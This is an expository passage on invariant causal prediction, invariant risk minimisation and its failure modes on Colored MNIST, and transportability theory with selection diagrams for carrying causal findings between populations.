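The second row shows why ICP often returns the empty set. The data show that the blood test is unstable and exposure is stable. But severity has the same distribution in both hospitals, so the empty set passes too, and its intersection with any other set is empty. ICP also returns the empty set when there is only one environment, or when the environments are so similar, or the samples so small, that the test cannot reject the empty set. The same happens if the hospital keeps two copies of the exposure record, since each copy passes without the other. More environments can only add to the inputs that ICP can identify, provided they do not change the mechanism of $Y$.

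Real data can contain enough variation. In experiments that switched off genes one at a time, Peters and colleagues found that the activity of the gene YMR321C varied much more than in ordinary samples, which ruled out the empty set of predictors. Once they took the activity of another gene, YPL273W, into account, the difference was no longer significant.

Researchers can also create environments by splitting a single dataset, but only on a variable that $Y$ does not influence. For example, they could split patients by year of admission but not by blood test result, because the result depends on severity and the split would disturb the relation between exposure and severity.

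The guarantee protects against naming a false cause, so an empty output satisfies it, but it does not ensure accurate predictions. In the medical example, the best prediction without any inputs is the average severity, which has an error of 2, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. An output that contains only some of the direct causes may not even have an invariant relation to $Y$.

### Invariant risk minimisation

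ICP has to test every subset of the inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. It also needs inputs that could plausibly be causes. In an image the inputs are pixels, and no subset of pixels causes the label "cow".

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for such cases. Its motivating example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the background and fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that the background is an unstable clue.

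*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) learns a representation $\Phi$, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every source environment } e.$$

The constraint requires the same classifier on top of $\Phi$ to be the best possible in every source environment. For squared error, this means the average of $Y$ given the features is the same in every environment where those features occur. IRM picks the representation with the lowest total risk among those that satisfy the constraint.

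IRM's constraint is weaker than ICP's, which can be an advantage. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with the same graph as the medical one, in which exposure and the noise in severity both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. ICP rejects exposure because the residuals vary more in the second environment. IRM can accept it because the best coefficient for exposure alone is 1 in both. A regression on both exposure and the blood test violates IRM's constraint because it gives the blood test a weight of 10/11 in one environment and 20/21 in the other.

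The two-level problem is very hard to solve, because every change to $\Phi$ changes the best classifier in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets $\Phi$ output the prediction itself and fixes $w$ at the number 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The derivative shows whether multiplying all predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the risk in that environment. If it would, $w = 1$ is not the best choice there, and the penalty is positive. With $\lambda = 0$ the method is ordinary training, and a larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to invariance.

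Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear setting, a predictor satisfies the constraint in all environments if it does so in enough source environments and these vary sufficiently. The number of environments required grows with the number of input dimensions. They tried but failed to extend the proof to nonlinear representations, which is the case that matters for images.

### Colored MNIST

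The standard test of IRM is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that a random quarter of the labels are flipped. Each image is then coloured red or green. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one source environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the target environment. In training, colour therefore predicts the label better than the digit's shape does, since shape is right 75% of the time in every environment.

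| Method | Accuracy in training (%) | Accuracy in the target environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

IRM did almost as well as a network that never saw the colours. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by its accuracy in the target environment, but chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with random settings and a squared loss, IRM still clearly beat ERM. But if they had chosen among the trained networks using only the source environments, they would have picked one that did notably worse in the target environment than always predicting zero.

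Other designs gave less encouraging results. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on another coloured version of MNIST, with two ways of dividing the training data into environments. IRM did no better than ERM with either division, although a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly.

### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many environments IRM needs. In its model, each example has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, some invariant features and $d_e$ unstable ones. Each feature equals the label times a strength, plus Gaussian noise. The strengths of the unstable features vary between environments, and the learner receives only a mixture of all the features.

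IRM can select a predictor that uses unstable features. Suppose there are two such features, such as the greenness and the brightness of the background, with noise of variance 1. Their strengths are 1 and 0.5 in one source environment, and 0.5 and 1 in the other. Their sum has a strength of 1.5 in both environments, so the best way to use the sum is the same in both, which satisfies IRM's constraint. The sum also carries information about the label, so including it lowers the risk, and IRM selects a predictor that uses it over the truly invariant one. In a target environment with strengths of $-1$ and $-0.5$, the sum points to the wrong label.

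A third source environment with strengths of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because the sum would have a strength of 2 there. No other weighted combination of the two features works in all three environments. In general, each environment adds one equation that the $d_e$ weights must satisfy. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that when the features mix linearly, the invariant predictor is the solution of IRM if and only if the number of source environments exceeds $d_e$, apart from degenerate cases. This holds even with unlimited data from each environment. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses only unstable features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training risk than the invariant one.

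That is a demanding condition. An image may have hundreds of unstable features, while a medical dataset usually comes from a handful of hospitals.

When the features mix nonlinearly, more environments may not help either. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to the training data, and all the features, as ERM would, on every other input. An input counts as close if its unstable features lie in a ball around the values typical of a source environment. In high dimensions these balls contain almost all the training data. With 1,000 unstable features and one reasonable choice of radius, fewer than one training example in 30 trillion falls outside. The penalty is then practically zero, and this predictor would be indistinguishable from the invariant one on any realistic dataset.

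In a target environment far enough from all the sources, almost every input falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the unstable features there reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%. The same construction works for several later variants of IRM, including V-REx, which penalises differences in risk between environments.

This result shows that a bad predictor can score almost perfectly on the IRM objective, but it does not show that training would find such a predictor. Kamath and colleagues also note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets a predictor in effect memorise where the training data lie. The construction does not apply to Colored MNIST, where the target contains the same kinds of red and green digits as the sources, in different proportions.

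### What the gradient penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a different failure that occurs even when the environments overlap completely. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$. In their example, the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The colour disagrees with the label with probability $\beta$, which is 0.2 and 0.25 in the two source environments and 0.9 in the target.

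Let $a$ be the prediction when digit and colour both point to $+1$, and $b$ the prediction when the digit points to $+1$ and the colour to $-1$. By symmetry the other two predictions are $-a$ and $-b$. For the squared error, the derivative in IRMv1 is zero when the average of the squared prediction equals the average of the prediction times the label, which here gives

$$(0.9 - 0.8\beta)\,a^2 + (0.1 + 0.8\beta)\,b^2 = (0.9 - \beta)\,a + (\beta - 0.1)\,b.$$

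Both sides are linear in $\beta$, so if they are equal for two values of $\beta$, they are equal for all of them. Two of the four solutions, $a = b = 0$ and $a = b = 0.8$, ignore the colour because $a = b$. The other two, $(0.96, 0.29)$ and $(0.29, 0.96)$, depend on the colour but still have zero penalty in every environment. Of the four, $(0.96, 0.29)$ has the lowest training loss, so a large $\lambda$ leads to that solution.

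| Predictor | $a$ | $b$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.2$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.25$ | Loss at $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

With half the squared error as the loss, IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, does worse than ERM in the target environment, while full IRM does much better than either. IRMv1's derivative shows only whether multiplying all predictions by the same number would reduce the loss. Full IRM requires the average label for a given prediction to be the same in every environment. When the third predictor outputs 0.96, the average label is 0.95 in one source environment and 0.93 in the other, but 0 in the target. The difference between the two source environments is enough for full IRM to reject this predictor. Adding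 source environments with $\beta$ below 0.28 makes no difference to IRMv1.

The failure was milder with neural networks and actual images, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same loss in the target environment. Sampling error is also a problem, because the predictor that always outputs zero may be the only one that satisfies the zero-derivative condition if the proportions in three source environments differ from their true values by as little as half a percentage point. In practice, $\lambda$ therefore has to be finite, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

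Full IRM can also choose a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues describe one invariant predictor whose loss is 0.47 in every environment and another whose loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.5 depending on the environment. If the second has the lower loss in all the source environments, IRM selects it, although its worst-case loss is higher.

Still, two environments can be enough to find the invariant predictors in some families. Kamath and colleagues proved that if the inputs and labels take finitely many values and the probabilities are analytic functions of some parameter, then almost any two environments are enough to identify which predictors are invariant in the full sense. An analytic function can be described by a power series, so its values on a small interval determine the rest. The two-bit example fits this case, since each probability is a simple formula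 in $\beta$. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many source environments may not be enough, because the functions' values in the range seen in training don't determine their values outside it.

### Which relation stays the same?

IRM looks for features that predict $Y$ in the same way everywhere. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, showed that this can be the wrong goal. One of their examples is a system that screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease in 11 clinics in Thailand. The lighting, the age of the camera and the use of eye drops affect the photograph but not the disease. They can still be associated with the disease, for example if staff leave the lights on for patients with poor eyesight, and the strength of the association can vary between clinics.

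Wang and Veitch study shifts in which a hidden common cause links such nuisance factors to $Y$ and only the distribution of that common cause changes. They prove that every shift of this kind fits one of three causal structures. For each structure, they derive a property that must hold for the part of the input that the nuisance factors don't affect.

| Structure | Example | What is the same in every environment | Robust prediction? |
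|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal: $Y$ causes the stable features | Eye disease and damaged blood vessels in the photograph | Distribution of the features given $Y$ | Yes, if $P(Y)$ changes little |
| Confounded descendant: the stable features cause $Y$, and the hidden variable affects $Y$ only through them | Medical tests, some of which measure causes of a disease | Distribution of $Y$ given the features | Yes |
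| Confounded outcome: the stable features cause $Y$, but the hidden variable also affects $Y$ directly | Product reviews and whether readers find them helpful | Distribution of the features | No guarantee |

IRM fits the confounded-descendant structure. In the anti-causal case, label shift usually rules out the invariant relation that IRM requires. In the confounded-outcome case, even a perfect representation may be of little use. The hidden variable acts on $Y$ directly, so the relation between the features and $Y$ can change in any way between environments, as it did with unrecorded causes of severity. Enforcing a property that is wrong for the causal structure can even make a predictor rely more on the nuisance factors.

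In a small experiment with the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, Wang and Veitch let the label cause both the digit and the colour, and varied the share of $-1$ labels from 10% to 90% across four source environments. IRM then relied on the colour, and its outputs imply an accuracy of about 43% in a target environment with the colours reversed. A modified version, which first reweights the data so that the labels are equally common in every environment, ignored the colour and reached the optimum of 75%.

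They then generated the same imbalance by letting the digit cause the label and changing how common each digit was. Ordinary IRM reached the optimum, but the reweighted version learned only to output zero, because reweighting had destroyed the stable relation between digit and label. Many practitioners routinely balance their labels without realising that this amounts to a causal assumption.

One remedy works for all three structures. If somebody can list the nuisance factors and alter them artificially, for example by changing the brightness of each photograph, they can train a learner to keep its representation the same under every alteration. Wang and Veitch proved that this gives the best representation unaffected by the nuisance factors if the alterations cover all possible values of those factors and change nothing else. Alterations rarely meet that condition in full, and careless ones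 can do harm. For example, changing the colour of a bird in a photograph may make it look like a different species. The remedy also doesn't restore a guarantee in the confounded-outcome case, where the relation to $Y$ itself may change.

### Guarantees with limited data

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave a more favourable account of IRM, comparing it with ERM in models where the relation between the stable features and $Y$ is the same in every environment. Under covariate shift, the two methods approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. If the inputs also include effects of $Y$ or variables that share a hidden cause with $Y$, ERM stays biased however much data it has. A version of IRM that allows a small violation $\epsilon$ of the constraint gets to within a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right predictor, with a sample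 size that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. The paper's experiments on four versions of Colored MNIST agreed with the theory. IRM did much better on three, and neither method was clearly better on the version with covariate shift.

This is consistent with Rosenfeld and colleagues' result, since the proof also requires many environments. The number grows as $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and polynomial equations of degree $p$, so 100 inputs and quadratic equations require on the order of 10,000 environments.

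*PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations* (Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai, 2022) instead relaxes the goal to approximate invariance with high probability. However many source environments there are, a coincidence that holds in all of them may fail in the next, and in the extreme case the source environments are all identical. Parulekar and colleagues therefore assume that the source and target environments are drawn at random from the same population. Each environment is an intervention on the same linear SCM that leaves the mechanism of $Y$ unchanged. Coincidences that hold in every source environment will then probably hold in the target too. With $n$ variables, a number of source environments proportional to $n^4/\delta$ ensures that relations that are approximately invariant across them are also approximately invariant in a new environment with probability at least $1 -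 \delta$. If the interventions only affect a small fixed set of variables, each with few direct causes, the number no longer depends on $n$.

The proof does not assume *faithfulness*, the common condition that independences in the data come from the causal graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. But the guarantee covers a typical new environment, not the worst one, and it concerns the stability of a relation rather than the accuracy of a predictor. When the environments are a random sample, a simpler check works without a causal model. If a predictor does well in all of 30 held-out hospitals drawn at random from a population, one can be 95% confident that it will do well in at least 90% of the hospitals in that population.

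### Choosing the structure from data

Wang and Veitch leave the user to decide which causal structure applies. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) introduces SaCRL, a method that tries to make this choice from the data. SaCRL measures how strongly the current representation violates each of the three invariance properties. It then minimises the prediction loss in the worst-affected environments plus a penalty close to the smallest of the three violations. The idea is that a representation can satisfy the right property and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy a wrong one. The penalty starts as a blend of all three violations and gradually concentrates on one, so that the method doesn't settle on a property too early from noisy estimates. SaCRL also needs environments that differ enough to tell the structures apart.

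In simulations with an anti-causal structure, SaCRL identified that structure in 68% of runs with 500 examples and 95% with 5,000. On Colored MNIST, with 5,000 images per source environment, Behnam and Wang report the following accuracies in the target environment.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2 | 11.3 |
| V-REx | 24.3 | 12.8 |
| IRM | 21.3 | 13.2 |
| CIRCE (always assumes the anti-causal structure) | 10.3 | 0.5 |
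| SaCRL | 45.2 | 10.0 |

SaCRL did best by a wide margin but still scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so its predictor still relied on colour to a harmful extent. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the target environment, which a user facing a new environment could not do. IRM scored 21.3% here but 66.9% in the original experiment with the same colour proportions, so training details such as the amount of data and the choice of settings seem to matter at least as much as the objective.

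Behnam and Wang report that SaCRL found the right structure, which they take to be the anti-causal one, in 92% of runs. That figure is hard to interpret. In the original recipe, the digit determines the label, up to random flips, and the label determines the colour. Wang and Veitch had pointed out that when labels are equally common in every environment, the two-bit data fit both the anti-causal and the confounded-descendant structure, and enforcing either structure's property favours the digit over the colour. CIRCE enforced the supposedly correct property and still relied almost entirely on colour, which Behnam and Wang attribute to its fixed penalty and the limited training budget.

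They also applied SaCRL to PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Nobody knows the true causal structure of this data. The method selected the anti-causal structure when the paintings or the sketches were held out, and the confounded-descendant structure when the photographs or the cartoons were held out. In all four cases a statistical test rejected even the best-fitting of the three invariances, so none of them held exactly in the training data.

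## When does a finding from one setting carry over to another?

Invariant causal prediction and IRM keep the relations that are the same in every source environment and discard the rest, which can waste information. If a treatment works better in old people than in young ones, its average effect will differ between two cities with different age distributions, so it is not invariant. But someone who knows that the cities differ only in age can correct for that and still use one city's result in the other.

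*Transportability* theory determines when such a correction is possible. It was first developed to predict a treatment's effect in a target environment where researchers can observe but not experiment, using experimental results from another environment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that earlier work mostly listed "threats", or reasons a result might not generalise. They set out to state the assumptions under which it does.

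### Selection diagrams

A *selection diagram* is a causal graph that describes two environments. It adds *selection nodes* to the usual variables and arrows. An arrow from a selection node into a variable means that the variable's mechanism may differ between the source and target environments. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) compares these nodes to switches that determine which environment's model applies.

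Leaving a variable without a selection node means assuming that its mechanism is the same in both environments, so adding a node only removes an assumption. Even without a node, the variable's distribution may differ between environments, because its causes may be more common in one than in the other. If every variable has a node, the environments need not share any mechanism, and the source experiment is no help.

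A single selection node can represent a complicated change. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) studies treatments that also affect people connected to the person treated, as vaccines do. One of its selection nodes represents a change in who is connected to whom, which alters each person's position in the network and their neighbours' characteristics and level of treatment. Other differences fit the framework less well. The basic theory assumes that both environments have the same causal arrows, and Pearl and Bareinboim leave out differences that arise from how researchers chose their samples.

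### Reweighting by age

Pearl and Bareinboim's first example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose results somebody wants to use in New York. Suppose nobody recovers from a disease without treatment, and the treatment cures 10% of young patients and 40% of old ones. Half the patients in Los Angeles are old, so the average effect there is 0.25. In New York, 80% are old.

Let $X$ be the treatment, $Y$ recovery and $Z$ age. Age influences both recovery and, outside the trial, who seeks treatment. The diagram has one selection node, which points to age. Writing $P$ for Los Angeles and $P^*$ for New York,

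$$
\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(x)) \\
&= \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z) \\
&= \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line averages over age groups. The second holds because treatment doesn't change anyone's age. The third replaces New York's cure rate for each age group with Los Angeles's, which is valid because the cities differ only in age. The resulting *transport formula* combines experimental results from the source with the target's observed age distribution. Here it gives $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.34$.

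Demographers have used this calculation for about a century and call it standardisation. Selection diagrams add a test of when it is valid. We remove all arrows into $X$, since a trial assigns treatment at random, and check whether $X$ and $Z$ together block every path from the selection nodes to $Y$. Holding a variable fixed blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows on the path point into it. In that case, fixing the variable or one of its effects opens the path, just as two independent coins become associated once we learn that at least one shows tails. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set $Z$ that passes the test *S-admissible*. If its members are also unaffected by the treatment, the formula above is correct.

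The test also identifies differences that don't matter. If doctors in New York prescribe the treatment more often, the selection node points to $X$, and removing the arrows into $X$ disconnects that node. The trial result then needs no correction for that difference.

### A different diagram needs a different formula

Now suppose researchers recorded language skills but not age. In Los Angeles, 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones have good skills. Skill has no effect on treatment or recovery, but it indicates age, so the treatment cures 34% of patients with good skills and 16% of the others. In New York, 65% of patients have good skills. Reweighting by skill gives an estimated cure rate of $0.65 \times 0.34 + 0.35 \times 0.16 = 0.277$, which may be too high or too low.

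| Why 65% of New York's patients have good skills | True effect there |
|---|---|
| Half the patients are old, as in Los Angeles, but half of the young have good skills | 0.25 |
| Skill depends on age as in Los Angeles, but 75% of patients are old | 0.325 |
| Skill rather than age determines how well the treatment works, and more patients have it | 0.277 |

All three explanations fit the trial results and the skill figures equally well. In the first, the original average of 0.25 carries over unchanged, and reweighting introduces an error because the cure rate at each skill level differs between the cities. It differs because a New Yorker with good language skills is likely to be younger than a Los Angeles patient with the same skills. More data on treatment, skill and recovery in Los Angeles would not show which explanation is correct.

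The formula changes again if the treatment affects $Z$. Medical trials often measure a variable that responds quickly, such as cholesterol, because the outcome of interest, such as heart disease, takes years to appear. Suppose that among patients on a drug, 90% of those whose cholesterol falls stay healthy, against 70% of the others. Cholesterol falls in 60% of the treated patients in the source trial, so 82% of them stay healthy. In the target environment it falls in only 30% of people who take the drug, and in 10% of the population as a whole. If the environments differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, the right formula is

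$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid x).$$

The weights come from people who take the drug, so the prediction is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.76$. Weights from the whole population would give 0.72, because most of that population never took the drug.

This formula is still valid if taking the drug and heart disease share a hidden cause, because the source trial randomised the drug, but not if cholesterol shares a hidden cause with either of them. If health-conscious people both take the drug and eat less fat, the 30% partly reflects their diet. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that a second experiment in the target environment would remove the confounding between taking the drug and cholesterol. It would only have to measure cholesterol, so nobody would need to wait years for cases of heart disease.

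The worst place for a selection node is the outcome itself. If New York's hospitals may provide different aftercare, the cure rates of 10% and 40% may not hold there, and knowing the age distribution doesn't help. Without outcomes from New York, the effect there could be anything. If there are records of outcomes, and only age influences both treatment and recovery, researchers can estimate the effect by comparing treated and untreated New Yorkers of the same age, but the Los Angeles trial would contribute nothing to that estimate.

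Knowing more about the outcome's mechanism can allow part of the result to carry over. Suppose a drug cures a quarter of the patients who would not recover on their own, and harms nobody. In the source environment, 20% recover without the drug, so 40% recover with it. In the target, better nursing raises recovery without the drug to 60%. If the drug works independently of the nursing, it should cure a quarter of the remaining 40%, for a recovery rate of 70% and an effect of 0.1. The calculation needs only one outcome figure from the target, the 60%, which can come from hospital records if nobody there takes the drug yet.

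An ordinary selection diagram doesn't show this, because the drug and the nursing are both part of the mechanism of $Y$. Anders Huitfeldt and co-authors had concluded that selection diagrams may not help with effects that vary between populations, and Pearl (2019) responded in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*. A paper of the same title by Cinelli and Pearl uses a refined diagram that separates the parts of the outcome's mechanism, so that some can differ in the target while the others stay the same.

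### The completeness theorem

When a hidden variable influences both treatment and outcome, and the outcome's mechanism may differ, even complete records from the target are not enough to determine the treatment's effect there. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove this with two small models in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*. In both models, half the population has a hidden trait, and outside trials exactly the people with the trait take the treatment. In the source environment, people recover if they have the trait or take the treatment, but not both. So nobody in the source records recovers, although in a trial half of the treated group and half of the untreated group do.

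The models differ only in the target. In the first model, the rule is reversed, so people recover if they have both the trait and the treatment, or neither. In the second, everybody recovers.

| | Recover in source records | Recover in source trial | Recover in target records | Recover if everyone in the target takes the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Second model | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

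No analysis of the first three columns can determine the fourth. The obstacle can also arise before the outcome. In the cholesterol example, the same problem occurs if drug use and cholesterol share a hidden common cause and the cholesterol mechanism may differ between settings, because uncertainty about cholesterol creates uncertainty about heart disease.

Bareinboim and Pearl give an algorithm that finds all such obstacles. It splits the target effect into factors, grouping variables that share hidden causes. For each factor, it checks whether we can take the factor unchanged from the source experiment or compute it from observations of the target. If every factor passes, the algorithm combines them into a transport formula. Otherwise it returns the part of the diagram that causes the failure.

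The algorithm is provably *complete*. Whenever it fails, there are two models that fit the diagram and imply the same observations in both environments and the same results for every possible experiment in the source, but different effects in the target. No statistical method can therefore determine the effect from the same information. Doing so requires new data or an extra assumption, such as linear equations.

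One practical benefit is that researchers can run the algorithm before collecting any data. Take a treatment that affects $W$, which affects $Z$, which affects $Y$, where only the mechanism of $Z$ may differ and a hidden variable influences both treatment and outcome. The formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z) \sum_w P(w \mid do(x))\,P^*(z \mid w).$$

From the target environment, researchers need only the relation between $W$ and $Z$. They don't have to measure treatment or outcomes there.

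The theorem assumes that the diagram is correct. If New York's aftercare is worse and halves both cure rates, the true effect is 0.17. Someone who left the selection node on recovery out of the diagram would still get 0.34 from the algorithm, without warning. Completeness guarantees that the algorithm finds a formula whenever the assumptions justify one, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions are true.

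Even with the right diagram, the answer may not be very useful. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases. If the effect is not transportable, the theory gives no number, although it may still be possible to limit the effect to a range. If nobody has data from the target, a valid formula can be impossible to evaluate, as the age formula would be without New York's age distribution. A selection node also indicates only that a mechanism may differ, so the diagram looks the same whether aftercare differs slightly or has collapsed completely.

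### From treatment effects to predictors

A model that predicts disease from a patient's records usually takes as input a *representation*, which is some function of many features. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, in *Transportable Representations for Domain Generalization*, call a representation transportable if the probability of the label given the representation is the same in every target model that fits the diagram and the source data. They assume that there are no data from the target.

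Under covariate shift, a representation that compresses the original features can lose their guarantee of transportability, even with unlimited source data. Suppose that 90% of people with only a first risk factor develop a disease, compared with 20% of people with only a second one, and that these rates are the same everywhere. A representation that counts risk factors is not transportable, because the disease rate among people with a count of one can be anything between 20% and 90%, depending on the mix of these two groups in the target. A representation that lists the factors is transportable, and so is a sum with random weights, since each combination of factors almost certainly gives a different total.

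A diagram can also justify predictions from relations that are not invariant. For example, two source hospitals, A and B, may differ in both the strain of a disease and the machine that tests for it. Exposure causes the disease, the disease affects the test result, and there are no hidden common causes. We know that the target hospital has the same strain as A and the same machine as B.

| Hospital | Ill, among exposed patients | Test positive, among the ill | Test positive, among the healthy | Ill, among exposed patients who test positive |
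|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| B | 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Target | 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% |

The disease rate comes from A and the test's accuracy from B. Bayes' rule combines them:

$$P^*(y \mid x_1, x_2) \propto P_A(y \mid x_1)\,P_B(x_2 \mid y).$$

The resulting 90% does not occur in either source hospital. Training on the pooled data would give a figure between 60% and 69%. Invariant causal prediction would find no usable relation, because the disease rate differs between A and B whether or not one takes the test into account.

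Jalaldoust and Bareinboim tested the same idea on randomly generated causal models with four features. A predictor trained on the pooled sources did only slightly better than guessing, and more data did not help. A predictor that used only the single invariant feature, a cause of the label, did better. A third predictor, based on the transport formula, also used non-causal features and did clearly better than both as the source data grew. This counts against the advice to use only causes, but the method was given the true causal diagram, which a hospital would have to supply from its own knowledge.

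### When invariance can replace the diagram

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also study the case where no diagram is available, using two general assumptions instead. The first, *causal mechanistic stability*, is that the environments share a causal graph and any mechanism that is the same in all source environments is also the same in the target. A mechanism that varies among the sources may take a new form in the target.

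Under this assumption, the target could be identical to any source environment. A prediction that is right for every possible target must therefore be right in each source. So a representation can be transportable only if it is invariant, meaning that it predicts the label in the same way in every source.

Invariance across the source environments is sufficient for transportability only if it is not a coincidence. The second assumption, *r-faithfulness*, is that whenever a representation predicts the label equally in two source environments, the diagram contains a structural reason for it. Together the two assumptions give a duality theorem: a representation is transportable if and only if it is invariant across the sources. A statistical test on source data can then replace a graphical test when the diagram is unknown.

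The second assumption is strong. The sum of greenness and brightness in Rosenfeld and colleagues' example violates it, because the sum predicted the label equally well in both source environments only by chance. The theorem therefore doesn't cover such cases, which are what make IRM unreliable with few environments.

Stability also supports fewer conclusions than a diagram does. The strain and the machine both differ between hospitals A and B, so under stability alone, the target's strain or machine could differ from those at both hospitals, and the 90% no longer follows. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim give the example of using economic data from the United States and China to make predictions about India. An expert could name specific ways India's economy differs from both, but stability alone doesn't rule out that it is identical to one of them.

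Their analysis also identifies a gap in IRM for classifiers that minimise the error rate. Such a classifier's output depends only on whether the label's probability is above one half. If a representation gives a probability of 60% in one environment and 90% in another, the same classification is best in both, so IRM's constraint holds even though the relation between representation and label has changed. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim propose a stricter version, which requires the best classification to be the same across environments however the two kinds of error are weighted. This is equivalent to full invariance, but they leave open whether training with limited data can achieve it.

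### Can anyone check the missing nodes?

The main objection to the theory, as to invariance, is that source data cannot confirm an assumption about the target. No trial in Los Angeles, however large, can show that recovery works the same way in New York. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that judging how two populations differ demands more knowledge than drawing a causal graph of one. They argue that any justified transfer of findings requires this knowledge, and that a diagram lets others criticise assumptions that researchers would otherwise make in private.

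Algorithms can learn part of a causal graph from data, and Bareinboim and Pearl suggest using them where knowledge is lacking. But observational data usually fit several graphs. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) address this problem for an agent that learns by trial and error which interventions work best. Their method considers all the graphs that fit the data and keeps each set of interventions that might be best in at least one of them. This accounts for uncertainty about the graph's arrows, but not about which mechanisms differ in an unobserved setting.

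Replicated experiments suggest that differences in participants' recorded characteristics often don't fully explain why results vary between sites. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, analysed 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites tested 25 hypotheses from the social sciences. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's result from the other's, adjusting for recorded characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The prediction intervals contained the actual results less often than they would have if those characteristics explained the differences between sites. This happened even though the laboratories followed the same procedures as closely as they could, and one project had invited only laboratories whose participants seemed likely to reproduce the original finding. Jin and colleagues also cite an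 analysis of welfare-to-work programmes in which changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

These results don't contradict the theory, which doesn't guarantee that a few demographic variables will be S-admissible. But they show that it is risky to leave out the selection node on the outcome by default, even for carefully matched experiments.

Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2026), in *Transportability without Graphs*, argue that data cannot identify a selection diagram, and propose a method that doesn't need one. It compares a trial in the source with ordinary records from the target, including treatments and outcomes. Suppose that patients with the same recorded characteristics $Z$ have the same recovery rate in the trial as in the target's records:

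$$P(y \mid do(x), z) = P^*(y \mid x, z).$$

The simplest explanation is that $Z$ accounts for both the differences between the environments and the confounding in the target. The method searches for a set of characteristics with this property and gives no estimate if it finds none.

The method could still accept a wrong figure if two errors cancel. Suppose the treatment cures 50% of patients in the trial but would cure only 40% in the target. If doctors in the target give it mainly to healthier patients, the records there may also show 50%, and the method would accept that figure. Lelova and colleagues assume that such coincidences don't occur.

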